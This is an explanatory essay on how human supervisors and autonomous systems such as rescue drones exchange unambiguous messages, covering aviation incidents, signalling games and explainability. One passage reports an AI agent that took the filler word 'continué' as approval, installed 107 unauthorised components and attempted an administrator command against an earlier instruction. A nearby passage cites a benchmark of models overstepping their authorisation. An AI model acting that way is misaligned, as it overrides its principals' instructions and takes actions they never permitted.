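# Unambiguous Communication Between Humans and Supervised Autonomous Systems

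## Supervised autonomy and the messages it depends on

In supervised autonomy, a machine selects and carries out actions while a person, the supervisor, monitors it, gives it orders and can redirect or stop it. Examples include an airliner on autopilot and a drone that searches a riverbank while someone watches from a ground station. Because the supervisor no longer holds the controls, nearly all their knowledge of the machine and influence over it depends on messages. Communication between the two is unambiguous when all the ways the receiver could read a message call for the same action, and one of those readings is what the sender meant. This requirement has no single founding text. Human factors researchers, aviation regulators, roboticists, machine-learning researchers and specialists in formal methods (the mathematical checking of software) each have their own version of it and their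 own name for it.

An older name for the arrangement is supervisory control. In the engineer Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, quoted in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024), one or more people set intermittent subgoals for a computer and receive intermittent feedback from it, while the computer runs the continuous loop of sensing and acting. Because the feedback is intermittent, a supervisor's order may run for minutes before anyone sees how the machine interpreted it, whereas a driver steers continuously and sees a bad correction at once. Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five steps: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience.

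The vocabulary of supervised autonomy is loose. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "supervision" to cover both oversight and control, and say that academic and policy writers often fail to distinguish the two.

### Who decides, who acts, who can overrule

Under manual control, a person makes every decision and carries it out. With decision support, the machine supplies information or options, and the person still chooses and acts. In unsupervised operation, nobody is in a position to stop the machine. Supervised autonomy lies between decision support and unsupervised operation. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines the boundaries in some detail, sorting AI systems by the authority the human user keeps.

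| EASA level | Who decides | Who acts | What the person can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The person; the machine gathers and analyses information | The person | Nothing to overrule: the person has full authority |
| 1B, assistance | The person, with options from the machine | The person | Nothing to overrule: the person has full authority |
| 2A, cooperation | The person, or the machine under the person's direction | The machine | Every decision and action (full authority) |
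| 2B, collaboration | The machine takes some decisions in relative independence | The machine, for the tasks it holds | Every action (partial authority) |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The machine | The machine | Selected decisions and actions, upon an alert (limited authority) |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | The machine | The machine | Nothing: no person takes part |

Supervised autonomy covers levels 2A, 2B and 3A, though EASA uses the word "supervised" only for 2B. An automatic landing that the pilot can break off is an example of 2A. A virtual co-pilot that trades tasks with the human pilot during the flight is 2B. EASA's example of 3A is an operator who monitors a fleet of drones and terminates one drone's flight when an alert comes in. A system's level is fixed and describes the most it can do, so a 3A drone may spend part of a flight under much closer direction.

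EASA considers communication "paramount" at 2B, where tasks change hands in real time, but not at 2A, where the machine follows a fixed division of labour and sends feedback on its decisions and actions. The two levels differ in how rich the exchange must be, but messages at 2A must still be clear, because a pilot who misreads the feedback during an automatic landing may not know that there is anything to override. At 3A there may be very few messages, but the supervisor's authority starts with an alert, so if the alert fails or misleads, the system is in effect unsupervised.

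An older scale supports the same point. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation, and from the sixth upward the levels differ mostly in what the computer tells the human. At level 6 it gives notice of an action in plenty of time to stop it. At level 7 it reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it decides what to tell the human. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all. Sheridan later called the scale rudimentary and never meant it as a guideline, and critics have complained that nobody validated it empirically. Still, it shows how closely early researchers tied a person's control to the timing and content of reports.

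Issue 02 offers guidance only up to Level 2B. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August, which extends the framework to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for this level. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system sends an alert, while under delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the monitoring in place of a person. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and called for a workable role with training, alerting, override and recovery.

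### A rescue drone on a mission

Search and rescue gives a good view of the messages involved. The mission below is imaginary, but several of its parts come from *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), which works through river rescues with several drones. ("On the loop" is the usual phrase for a person who watches and can intervene; a person "in the loop" approves each action before the machine takes it.)

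A canoeist is missing on a river in flood. A supervisor at a ground station some kilometres away gives a drone the goal of searching a certain stretch of water, and limits it to flying above a minimum height and well clear of a power line. The drone picks its own route and, as it flies, reports its position, its battery charge and the leg it will fly next.

A firefighter supervising from the bank knows that victims tend to get trapped at obstructions, which rescuers call strainers, or in tree roots on the outer bank of a bend. The firefighter marks two such places as priority areas, and the drone changes its plan to fly lower and slower there and get sharper pictures. In the 2020 design, the drone shares this information with all the others, which saves the supervisor time but also means that one misread mark can send the whole fleet to the wrong bend.

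Then the camera picks up a shape among the roots. The drone sends the rescue boat the coordinates and an estimate of how likely the shape is to be a person, since it could also be a jacket. It asks the supervisor for permission to go below the minimum height for a closer look, and she agrees.

Many drones have a return-to-launch function, which flies them home without an order. The 2020 design turns this function off when a drone has found a victim and no other drone or rescue unit is near. That is sensible, but it looks odd to the supervisor, who expects the drone to be flying home and instead sees it hovering over the river while its battery runs down. It may be keeping a victim in view, or it may have a fault. If she assumes it has a fault and orders it home, she removes the only camera that has the canoeist in sight.

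The mission needs four kinds of message in each direction.

| Message | Content | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| **From the machine** | | |
| State | Position, health, current task | Whether the supervisor can leave it alone |
| Intention | The next action and its timing | Whether she can stop an action before it happens |
| Uncertainty | How likely it is that the machine's reading of the scene is wrong | Whether she checks for herself before anyone acts |
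| Request | A decision or fact that the machine lacks | What she answers, and how soon |
| **From the supervisor** | | |
| Goal | The result to pursue | Which actions the machine selects |
| Limit | What it must not do on the way | Which actions it rules out |
| Permission | Leave to do something that needs her consent | Whether it proceeds or waits |
| Override | An order to stop, return or hand over control | Whether it drops its own plan |

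The list does not include the reasons for a system's results. How a system arrived at them falls under what EASA calls explainability, and a supervisor can often do her job without that information.

Rescue teams have trouble with the communication channel before wording becomes an issue. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) lists delay and operator overload among the faults of current systems. Voice commands are unreliable in noise, and touchscreens make the operator look away at bad moments, so the paper proposes hand gestures for orders such as "halt". *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) draws on work with Danish and Spanish emergency services, whose staff want drones that can keep going by themselves while staying transparent and following local protocols. The ideal there is a single operator for a whole fleet.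 *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a ground station built for that purpose, for drones that fly without satellite navigation, but its developers had not yet tested it with first responders in a simulated rescue.

### Why monitoring is hard

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), argues that watching an automated system, such as a drone, is not lighter work than controlling it by hand. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where operators watched automatic controllers and took over in abnormal conditions. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator.

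One difficulty is that even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a display where very little happens for only about half an hour, according to Bainbridge, who cites vigilance studies going back to 1950. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself breaks down. Requiring the operator to keep a written log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

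Taking over is even harder. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm lacks that feel and must act on minimal information. The necessary skills have also weakened from disuse, and the process is probably already going wrong.

A more serious problem, Bainbridge thought, is that the operator must judge whether the computer is doing the job properly, even though the plant has a computer because it does the job better than the operator. She called this "an impossible task". In real time, a person can at most check whether the computer's decisions look acceptable in general.

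The half-hour limit probably doesn't apply well to the rescue drone, since a river in flood keeps the screen busy, and with several drones the supervisor is more likely to have too much to look at than too little. The argument about taking over seems to apply better. It rests on the time a person needs to understand what is happening, and nothing suggests that this takes less time for a river than for a chemical plant.

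Operators who lose situation awareness, the running grasp of what is happening and what is likely to follow, notice trouble late or cannot respond to it properly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Tsamados and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the operators could neither find the cause of the failure nor see how to resolve it. They also discuss the US Patriot missile system, which has a record of firing on friendly forces and tracking "ghost targets". An Army investigation found unclear procedures for autonomous operation, missing training standards, and operators who commonly lost awareness of the aircraft tracks. As skills fade and complacency grows, organisations often respond by automating more, which can make the problem worse.

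*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) adds two problems for drone supervisors: automation bias (excessive trust in the machine's decisions) and a tendency to shift moral responsibility onto the machine.

Clear messages can solve only some of these problems, since no display can restore a lost skill. But two of Bainbridge's recommendations do concern the information that reaches the operator. The first is that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault also hides it. For example, a drone that makes up for a weak motor by working the others harder will look steady until it can no longer compensate. The second is that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where this is technically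 less efficient. Sending more messages is a poor substitute. Bainbridge warned that many flashing red lights confuse people, and cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work.

### Supervisor or teammate

Tsamados and colleagues think supervision is the wrong model for newer AI, specifically foundation models, which developers train on vast datasets for general use and which may answer the same input differently on different occasions. A supervisor cannot easily say what abnormal behaviour would look like in such a system, or decide in advance when to step in. Supervision is also what they call negative control, which corrects the machine after something has gone wrong. They prefer human–machine teaming, where tasks and roles shift between person and machine as the work goes on. Teaming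 needs a shared understanding of the task and of each member's abilities, good channels of communication, commitments that make behaviour predictable, and conventions that build up over time.

Teammates should send each other largely the same messages as in the rescue mission: changes of internal state, degrees of confidence, intended actions and notice of imminent ones. Teaming adds reports on the human's condition, such as fatigue, and a steady exchange of discoveries about the surroundings. Tsamados and colleagues quote one description in which the human can still step in while the machine works, by redirecting resources, revising goals and adding constraints. EASA's Level 2B similarly combines the two models, since its user collaborates with the machine and can still intervene in every action.

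So far, the case for teaming rests more on argument than on trials. A review of 76 empirical studies, which Tsamados and colleagues cite, found that researchers had mostly used laboratory simulations and games and had tested very little in real settings. The conventions may also make handovers harder. Tsamados and colleagues value them because a practised team develops unspoken rules, even a language of its own, and so needs less time to communicate. But a relief supervisor who takes over the river search at midnight knows none of those rules, and may misread a signal that was clear to the previous supervisor, or not understand it at all.

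## What makes a message unambiguous

A signal's clarity depends partly on what the receiver already knows and what they have to decide, so the same signal can be clear to one supervisor and unclear to another.

### Signalling games

The simplest model of unambiguous communication comes from *Convention* (1969), in which the philosopher David Lewis tried to explain how words could get their meanings by convention when nobody ever met to agree on them. In Lewis's signalling game, a sender who knows the state of the world picks a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal picks an action. Each state has one correct action, and both players win if the receiver takes it, so neither has any reason to deceive the other.

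Suppose the sender is a drone whose battery is either fine or low. Its lamp can be steady or flashing, and its supervisor can either leave it alone or call it home. If a steady lamp means "fine" and a flashing one means "low", the supervisor always responds correctly. The opposite code would work just as well, so the choice between them is a convention. Lewis called any such arrangement a signalling system, which *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) describes as a mapping from states to signals and from signals to responses.

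There is also a bad arrangement that is just as stable, in which the lamp stays steady whatever the battery's charge and the supervisor ignores it. She has no reason to watch a lamp that never changes, and flashing it would have no effect while she isn't looking. Game theorists call this pooling. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a pooling equilibrium as one where every type of sender (here, every state of the battery) sends the same signal with probability one. In a separating equilibrium, different types use signals from sets that do not overlap, so a low battery could have both a flash and a buzzer, as long as neither ever means anything else. With three or more states, partial pooling is also possible, where some states have their own signal and others share one.

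People can find separating codes by trial and error. In the experiments reported in *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), small groups quickly developed such codes, but were less likely to when there were more than two states or when some states were more common than others. Both conditions are normal in supervision, where a machine can be in many states and the dangerous ones are rare. If the battery is low one time in ten, a supervisor who ignores the lamp and always assumes the battery is charged will be right nine times out of ten, so she has little incentive to learn the code. This seems a good reason to settle the code before the mission.

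### Unambiguous for a decision

A supervisor doesn't need a different message for every state. A drone can report a battery at 61% and a battery at 62% as "fine" without losing anything the supervisor needs, because both call for the same response. In Lewis's game, however, every state has its own correct action, so pooling states under one message means the receiver will sometimes choose the wrong action.

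A message is unambiguous for a given decision if all the states the receiver still considers possible after getting the message in its context require the same action, and the true state is among them. A receiver who knows which action each state requires will then do the right thing, even without knowing exactly which state is true.

In a report from the machine, "state" means the condition of the machine or its surroundings, while in an order from the supervisor, it means what she wants done. "Context" is everything besides the message that affects its meaning, such as the current task, the previous exchange and the rules in force. Two actions count as the same if the supervisor would be equally happy with either.

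### How much "HOLD" leaves open

The definition gives a yes or a no. For a graded measure, information theory offers conditional entropy, written H(S|M,C): the uncertainty about the state S that remains, on average, once the receiver has the message M and the context C. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a single message in a single context, the formula is

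H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the probability that the receiver gives to state s, and the sum runs over all the states.

Suppose a drone is flying down a river and its supervisor sends "HOLD". The drone's software assigns a probability of 0.9 to "hover" and 0.1 to "keep heading", meaning stay on the present course. The remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. If those probabilities are accurate, a drone that always acts on the more likely reading will do the wrong thing one time in ten. Whether it should act or ask first depends on how disruptive a question would be and how harmful a mistake would be.

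Context can change these numbers a lot. Suppose the drone initially assigned equal probability to both orders, and reached 0.9 because supervisors are nine times as likely to say "HOLD" when they want it to hover as when they want it to stay on its heading. Now suppose the drone has just asked whether it should stay on its heading, and the answer to that question is yes nine times out of ten. The two ninefold factors cancel, so both readings become equally likely and the uncertainty rises to one bit.

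Context can also make the ambiguity harmless. If the drone is already hovering when "HOLD" arrives, "hover" and "carry on as you are" require the same action. The uncertainty about what she meant is still 0.47 bits, but the uncertainty about what to do is zero, so the order is unambiguous by the definition above. The entropy of the required action is therefore the better measure for supervision. It can never exceed the entropy of the state, because the state determines the action.

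Neither measure reflects the consequences of a misunderstanding. "HOLD" leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty whether the drone's course leads over open water or into a power line. Averaging can also hide a problem. If one message in a hundred is a "HOLD" like this one and the other 99 are perfectly clear, the average is below 0.005 bits, which looks excellent even though misreading that one message could send the drone into a power line.

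### Kinds of ambiguity

Aviation has the best records of orders and reports that went wrong. The linguist Steven Cushing, who analysed more than 200 incidents involving communication, describes many of them in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Pilot–Air Traffic Control Communications* (1995). He cites a study of 6,527 reports by pilots and controllers, of which 529 (about 8%) involved ambiguous phraseology. People file these reports when something has gone wrong, so that percentage is a poor guide to how often ordinary messages fail. Nearly all of the cases are between people, but the messages are much like those between a supervisor and a machine.

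The word "hold" is one of Cushing's examples. In aviation it always means to stop what you are doing, but in ordinary English it can also mean to continue, as in "hold your course". At Santa Ana, California, in 1981, a controller told an Air California flight to break off its landing because another aircraft was about to take off. The captain wanted to land anyway and told his first officer to ask if they could "hold". At nearly the same moment, the controller was telling the other aircraft to "go ahead and hold". The captain gave up the landing too late, and the aircraft hit the runway with its wheels up. According to the Aviation Safety Network, all 110 people on board survived, but 34 were injured. The word was probably not the only cause. The first officer seems to have understood his captain, since he asked the tower "Can we land", and the two flights also had similar call signs.

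People often don't realize that they use a word differently from each other. Galois' *Ontology, AI, and Human-Machine Teaming* describes a Midwestern driver whose partner, a New Yorker, asked for "the next left". The driver began to turn at the nearest junction, but the New Yorker meant the one after it.

**Reference.** A message can be ambiguous even when its words are clear, because it may be unclear what they refer to. In 1972 an Eastern Airlines jet crashed near Miami, killing 101 people. The crew had been busy with a fault in the nose gear when the approach controller saw on radar that they were losing height and asked how "things" were coming along. They had just fixed the gear, so they answered "OK", and he thought they meant their altitude.

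A message is ambiguous in scope when its words can be grouped in more than one way. A flight instructor wanted a pilot to ease back on the power just before touchdown and said "Back … on the power". The pilot heard "Back on … the power" and added power. An order to a drone to search "the bend and the island below the bridge" has the same fault, because "below the bridge" may apply to the island alone or to both places.

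A mode is a machine state that determines how the machine interprets inputs and what it will do next. The number 280 typed into a control panel may set a speed or an altitude, depending on the mode. Earlier parts of a conversation can likewise affect how a person interprets a number. A controller asked the pilot of a climbing aircraft for its airspeed and then said "Maintain 280", meaning flight level 280 (28,000 feet). The pilot, still thinking about airspeed, slowed to 280 knots and kept climbing. He read the order back as "280 knots", but the controller missed the word "knots".

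A statement or remark can be mistaken for permission. One controller turned down a request for 31,000 feet and added, "I can give you 290" (29,000 feet). He meant it as an offer, but the copilot took it as a clearance and started to climb. At Tenerife in 1977, a controller told a KLM crew "you are cleared to the Papa Beacon". He was describing their route after take-off, but the captain took it as permission to take off, which the controller had not yet given. Seconds later the crew radioed "We are now at takeoff", and the controller assumed the aircraft was waiting at the take-off point. It collided with another jumbo jet on the runway, killing 583 people.

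AI agents, which act on a user's behalf through software tools, make this mistake too. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that looked after the computers of a university research group. It had been arguing for a developer tool when the lead researcher wrote "continué", a habitual filler that meant "keep talking". The agent replied that it would install the tool "with your approval", and began installing it in the same turn. It installed 107 unauthorised components and was attempting an administrator command within twelve minutes. Cuadros and Maiga accept that the word alone was ambiguous. But six hours earlier the agent had acknowledged a message telling it not to install this tool, so the context should have ruled out reading "continué" as approval.

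*MobileGrail* (2026), which is about safety checks for agents that operate phones, allows an agent to fill in missing details of an ordinary request but not to add new operations. For example, the agent may take the address for a calendar entry from a booking confirmation. "Do what Ella tells you" does not authorise a transfer to Ella's account, but explicit permission to send her money up to a stated limit does.

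Even recent models often overstep their authority. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 286 tasks and found that they overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Setting the models to reason harder made almost no difference (19.1%, against 19.3% at low effort). Zhang and colleagues call instructions in natural language "inherently ambiguous", but their benchmark counts oversteps from any cause, so the 19.2% doesn't measure how often models misread instructions.

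### Precise, false and vague messages

A precise message can still be ambiguous. A controller at a southeast Asian airport cleared an aircraft to descend "two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The pilot apparently heard "two" as "to", read back "OK. Four zero zero" and descended to 400 feet, which led to a fatal accident. The written order has only one meaning, and the pilot felt no doubt about it, so the entropy of his beliefs was close to zero. The message still fails the second half of the definition, because the altitude the controller meant was not among the readings the pilot had left. Entropy measures only how unsure the receiver is, so it can be low even when the receiver is wrong. Pilots and controllers also tend to hear what they expect to hear, which adds to the problem.

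A false message need not be ambiguous. Suppose a drone with a faulty sensor reports its battery at 60% when it is really at 15%. The supervisor reads the report exactly as the designers intended, but it is useless for her decision because the true state is not among those she still considers possible. This cannot happen in Lewis's game, because the sender always knows the state. It is better to treat such a report as unambiguous but false, because the remedy is a better sensor rather than different wording. Bohlender and Köhl (2019) make a similar distinction in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*. In their sense, information is always true, but a representation can misrepresent, and what it represents depends on who or what processes it.

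A vague message may be enough. If the rule is to bring a drone home when its battery falls below 25%, a supervisor can act on "battery under a fifth" because every value below 20% calls for the same action. But a supervisor who must decide whether the drone can keep a victim in view for another four minutes needs a more precise report.

A vague order works when the receiver can fill the gaps. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of telling a robot to "put a glass of water down". A person would look for a table or some other safe place, and any table would do. A robot without that background knowledge might put the glass on the floor, or drop it. The order is therefore ambiguous for the robot, even though it is sufficient for a person.

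### The case for ambiguity

Ordinary language is full of ambiguity, even though ambiguity is dangerous. The linguist Noam Chomsky took this as a sign that language is not well designed for communication. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argued instead that any efficient communication system will be ambiguous as long as context provides information about meaning.

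Suppose a supervisor gives a drone four orders equally often. She uses "hover" and "carry on" only in the air, and "take off" and "stop the motors" only on the ground. Without context, an order has four possible meanings, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A drone that can detect whether it is flying has only two meanings to choose between, which is 1 bit. Two words are then enough, with "red" meaning hover or stop the motors and "green" meaning carry on or take off. A separate word for each order would repeat information the drone already has. Whenever context is informative, the uncertainty about meaning given the context, H(S|C), is smaller than the uncertainty without it, H(S). An efficient code conveys only the smaller amount, so its words are ambiguous to anyone who lacks the context.

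Their second argument is that ambiguity saves effort. If two meanings rarely come up in the same context, using the same short or familiar word for both makes communication easier and causes little confusion. Piantadosi and colleagues tested this on dictionaries and word lists for English, German and Dutch, and found that short and frequent words tend to have more meanings. The results for syllables fit less well, since longer syllables in German appeared in more words once frequency was taken into account. They also note that the trade-off can go the other way. The NATO alphabet replaces "A" and "B" with "Alpha" and "Bravo", which take longer to say but can still be understood over a noisy radio.

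I think the mathematics is hard to dispute, but the argument assumes, as Piantadosi and colleagues openly state, that speaker and listener have much the same code and are equally good at using context.

A supervisor and a machine may not use words with the same meanings or have the same information. Barnes and colleagues note that software agents work from formal models, such as if–then rules and probabilities, while people also rely on imagery, emotion and rules of thumb. Whether the two can come to mean the same thing by a word is a large question, but even when they do, they can interpret a message differently because they have different information.

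In the two-word code, "red" stops the motors in mid-air if a faulty sensor indicates that the drone has landed. The supervisor is sure that she ordered a hover, and the software allows only one reading, "stop the motors". *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) proves a similar, more general result. Two parties who start with the same beliefs and receive the same public signal can, if they are unaware of the ambiguity, agree on the probability of every sentence but disagree about the events the sentences describe. Both sides could accept "the order was red" while the supervisor expects a hover and the software stops the motors.

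*Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (Główka, Zubek and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) examines how much context a sender and receiver must share, using a version of Lewis's game in which the receiver must pick out one object from a set. If neither can use the context, the best code has a different signal for every object, but if both can, an ambiguous code may work. Surprisingly, an ambiguous code can also work when only the sender sees the context. For example, "We need to cut it" could call for a mower or a knife, but a speaker who knows that the listener has only a knife to hand can safely say it. In simulations of this case, neural networks under pressure to keep their vocabulary small developed a partly ambiguous code that was still almost perfectly accurate.

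The efficiency argument supports short orders only where the supervisor knows which actions are open to the machine. Her picture of the drone may be several seconds old, and the drone may have detected an obstacle that she cannot see. Context also reduces uncertainty only on average, and a particular context can increase it, as the drone's question about its heading did for "HOLD". Piantadosi and colleagues treat miscommunication as rare enough to ignore, as an approximation. That is reasonable in a theory of why languages have the words they have, since most misunderstandings in conversation waste only a few seconds. Saying "hover where you are" instead of "hold" also takes only an extra second or so, and avoiding one collision would justify that delay in a great many orders.

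## How unambiguous communication differs from explainability

Explainability is a system's capability to give people understandable, relevant information on how it produced its results. An order such as "Hover where you are" is clear even though it gives no reason for hovering. A machine that can explain all its decisions well may still misread a supervisor's orders, and the supervisor may still misread its next status report. Designers can easily confuse explainability with unambiguous communication because both should leave a person better informed about a machine.

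### What the terms mean

The definition above follows EASA's use of the word, but researchers have used it less consistently. In *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) collected published definitions of transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability, and found that each term had been used at least once to mean how well people can understand a system. Their own framework separates what a system does to inform its users from what the users end up knowing.

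A robot and a person searching a collapsed house illustrate the difference. If the robot heads for the kitchen silently, the person cannot make sense of its behaviour, and the system is incomprehensible. If it says "We should search through the kitchen", it discloses a decision, which is transparency. The person can now guess that the robot has noticed something urgent there, so the system is interpretable. If the robot adds that its sensors show two trapped people, it clarifies the decision by giving its cause, which is explainability. The person no longer has to guess how the sensor reading led to the decision, so the system is understandable.

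*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) is for engineers who have to build systems that explain themselves. It treats each of its terms as an ability of the system.

| Term | Verhagen and colleagues | Leue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The system discloses relevant facts about itself, such as goals, beliefs and actions, so that users can work with them | No separate definition |
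| Interpretability | How far users can give the disclosed facts a meaning and draw their own explanations from them | The system's ability to provide meaning in terms a person understands |
| Explainability | The system clarifies the disclosed facts by giving causes and connections | The system's ability to provide information that helps a person understand it |
| Understandability | How far users know the clarified facts and how these depend on one another | The system's ability to make a person understand its behaviour and reasoning |

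Under Verhagen and colleagues' definitions, designers can build transparency and explainability into a system, but they have to test it on users to find out whether it is interpretable or understandable. A user's interpretation can also be wrong.

Leue and colleagues define an explanation more formally, as information that contributes to a person's understanding of some matter, in a given context and for a given goal. The person represents a target group, such as maintenance workers, and has that group's typical background knowledge. After trying the definition on an imaginary traffic-control system, they added the requirements that the information be provably correct and the gain in understanding measurable. The matter can be almost anything about the system, including its behaviour, intentions and knowledge. Their definition is therefore wider than EASA's, which covers only how a system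 produced its results.

### Direction, content, timing and success

An explanation carries information from the machine to the person. The person may ask for it, but the question does not change the machine's plan. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation at set waypoints. On its way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to Waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why, the software answers from its stored record of sensor data, beliefs and plans. All information in this design passes through one central component so that the record has no gaps. Supervision also needs messages from the person to the machine, and a complete record of the rover's reasoning does not guarantee that the rover will correctly interpret an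 instruction such as "keep clear of the drums".

The content also differs, since an explanation gives reasons, while supervisory messages mostly concern states, intentions and orders. Verhagen and colleagues argue that disclosure alone lets a person overrule a system. For example, someone who hears that the robot is about to search the kitchen can send it to the basement instead. On their account, explanations improve this control and also let people dispute a decision, predict the next one, check that the reasoning is plausible and trace a decision to its cause. They present these as claims for others to test.

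Still, disclosure without reasons can be ambiguous. In another of their examples, a robot announces that it will save all the children first. It has this goal because of a norm that children are the most vulnerable, but a teammate could conclude that the robot knows of many children in the area and few adults. This misunderstanding doesn't matter if the teammate only has to carry the children to an ambulance, but a coordinator deciding how many adult stretchers to send could make a serious mistake.

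A message should therefore include a reason when different reasons would call for different actions. For example, when the rescue drone hovers over the river on a low battery, the supervisor cannot tell from "hovering" alone whether to intervene, but can from "hovering to keep a victim in view." The second message both reports the drone's status and explains it, so explainability and unambiguous communication overlap here.

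The two differ more clearly in timing. Leue and colleagues allow an explanation to come before, during or after the event. In their example, Bob tries several times to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later he gets a notification that the order failed because the machine was still being cleaned. The notification may explain the failure well, but it comes too late to help him get coffee. A light marked "cleaning" would have been more useful, even though it would have told him less about the failed order. A supervisor likewise needs a message while she can still act on it, whereas an account of why the rover avoided Waypoint B may be just as useful to an inspector a week later.

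Luckcuck and colleagues also want the rover to answer questions about things it will not do. An inspector might ask why it can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a storage drum. The software would run the instruction through its decision-making without moving the rover, and report the safety rule that blocks it. This could reveal a misunderstanding before a mission, when there is time to correct it. They suggest that the system should give less detail in an emergency, because a long answer could use up the time needed to avert the danger.

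The last difference is how to judge success. An explanation succeeds to the extent that it helps someone understand the system better, and a second explanation can add to the first. Researchers can measure the improvement by asking people questions before and after. An unambiguous message has to lead to the action the sender intended. To test that, researchers would give the message to several supervisors in the same situation and see whether they all took that action. The supervisors might all do so without learning anything about how the machine works. Someone who knows the drone's route-planning software thoroughly may also be unable to tell from its lamp whether it is about to land.

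### Explanations that are ambiguous and orders without reasons

A saliency map, a common kind of explanation, colours the parts of an image that counted most towards a classifier's result. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a red sports car "fast", and the map highlights the bodywork. This partly explains the label, since it indicates that the classifier relied on the car and not on the road or the sky. But the map does not show whether what mattered was that the highlighted area is part of a car, that it is red, or that it has a sporty shape.

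For a developer who has to correct the classifier, the difference is important. If colour was the cause, the training photographs need more slow red cars. If shape was the cause, those photographs may do nothing. The map is therefore ambiguous for the developer's decision, even though it is an explanation. (It also leaves open whether the classifier has any internal concept with the same meaning as the human word "sporty", which is a question of concept alignment.)

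*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) reports a case from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who compared two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, and the two looked very similar. In Lewis's signalling game, this would be close to pooling, because two very different states produce nearly the same signal. Anyone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

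The ambiguity of the saliency map is a fault of that method, and other kinds of explanation can be clearer. *Mind the Gap! Bridging Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Human Understanding* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) discusses counterfactuals, which state how the result would have differed if some aspect of the situation had been different. The developer would learn that colour mattered from the counterfactual "If the car had been green, the label would have been 'slow'".

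Clear messages without reasons are also common. When two airliners get too close, the collision-avoidance system in one cockpit may call out "Climb". The order is unambiguous, though the system does not explain how it estimated the other aircraft's path or why it chose a climb over a descent. An explanation may interest investigators afterwards, but hearing it during the flight would use up time the crew need for the manoeuvre.

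### How EASA widened its framework

EASA's guidance has changed in line with this distinction. Its first concept paper on machine learning, published in December 2021, covered only Level 1 systems, which inform or advise a person who then decides and acts. "AI explainability" was one of the paper's main building blocks. This suited advisory systems, because a pilot who has to accept or reject a suggestion will often want to know the reason for it.

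Issue 02 added Level 2, where the machine itself acts under human oversight. EASA replaced the explainability block with a wider one, "human factors for AI", and split explainability between that block and "AI assurance". Explanations for use during development and after operations now come under AI assurance, together with the rules for training and verifying the software. Explanations for use during operations, which EASA calls "operational explainability", stay under human factors, alongside human–AI teaming, interface style, and the management of errors and failures.

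Operational explainability takes up about eight of the chapter's 35 pages, and interaction and interfaces take up about ten. Page counts are a crude measure of importance, and EASA clearly still values explanations. But once machines began to act, it evidently thought the people overseeing them would need more than explanations.

### What explanations added in the RescueBot experiment

The best direct comparison of disclosure and explanation is *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022), an online experiment with 72 participants. Each participant was paired with RescueBot, a simulated robot in a simple two-dimensional world. Each pair had ten minutes to find eight injured people and animals among 28 figures and bring them to safety in a set order.

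Each participant worked with one of four versions of the robot, with 18 participants per version. The silent version spoke only to ask for essential help. The transparent version also reported its actions, findings and decisions, for example that it was moving to a certain area. The explainable version added reasons to these reports, for example that the area was the closest one nobody had searched. The adaptive version generally gave each reason only once, and it sent only the most important messages when less than five minutes remained.

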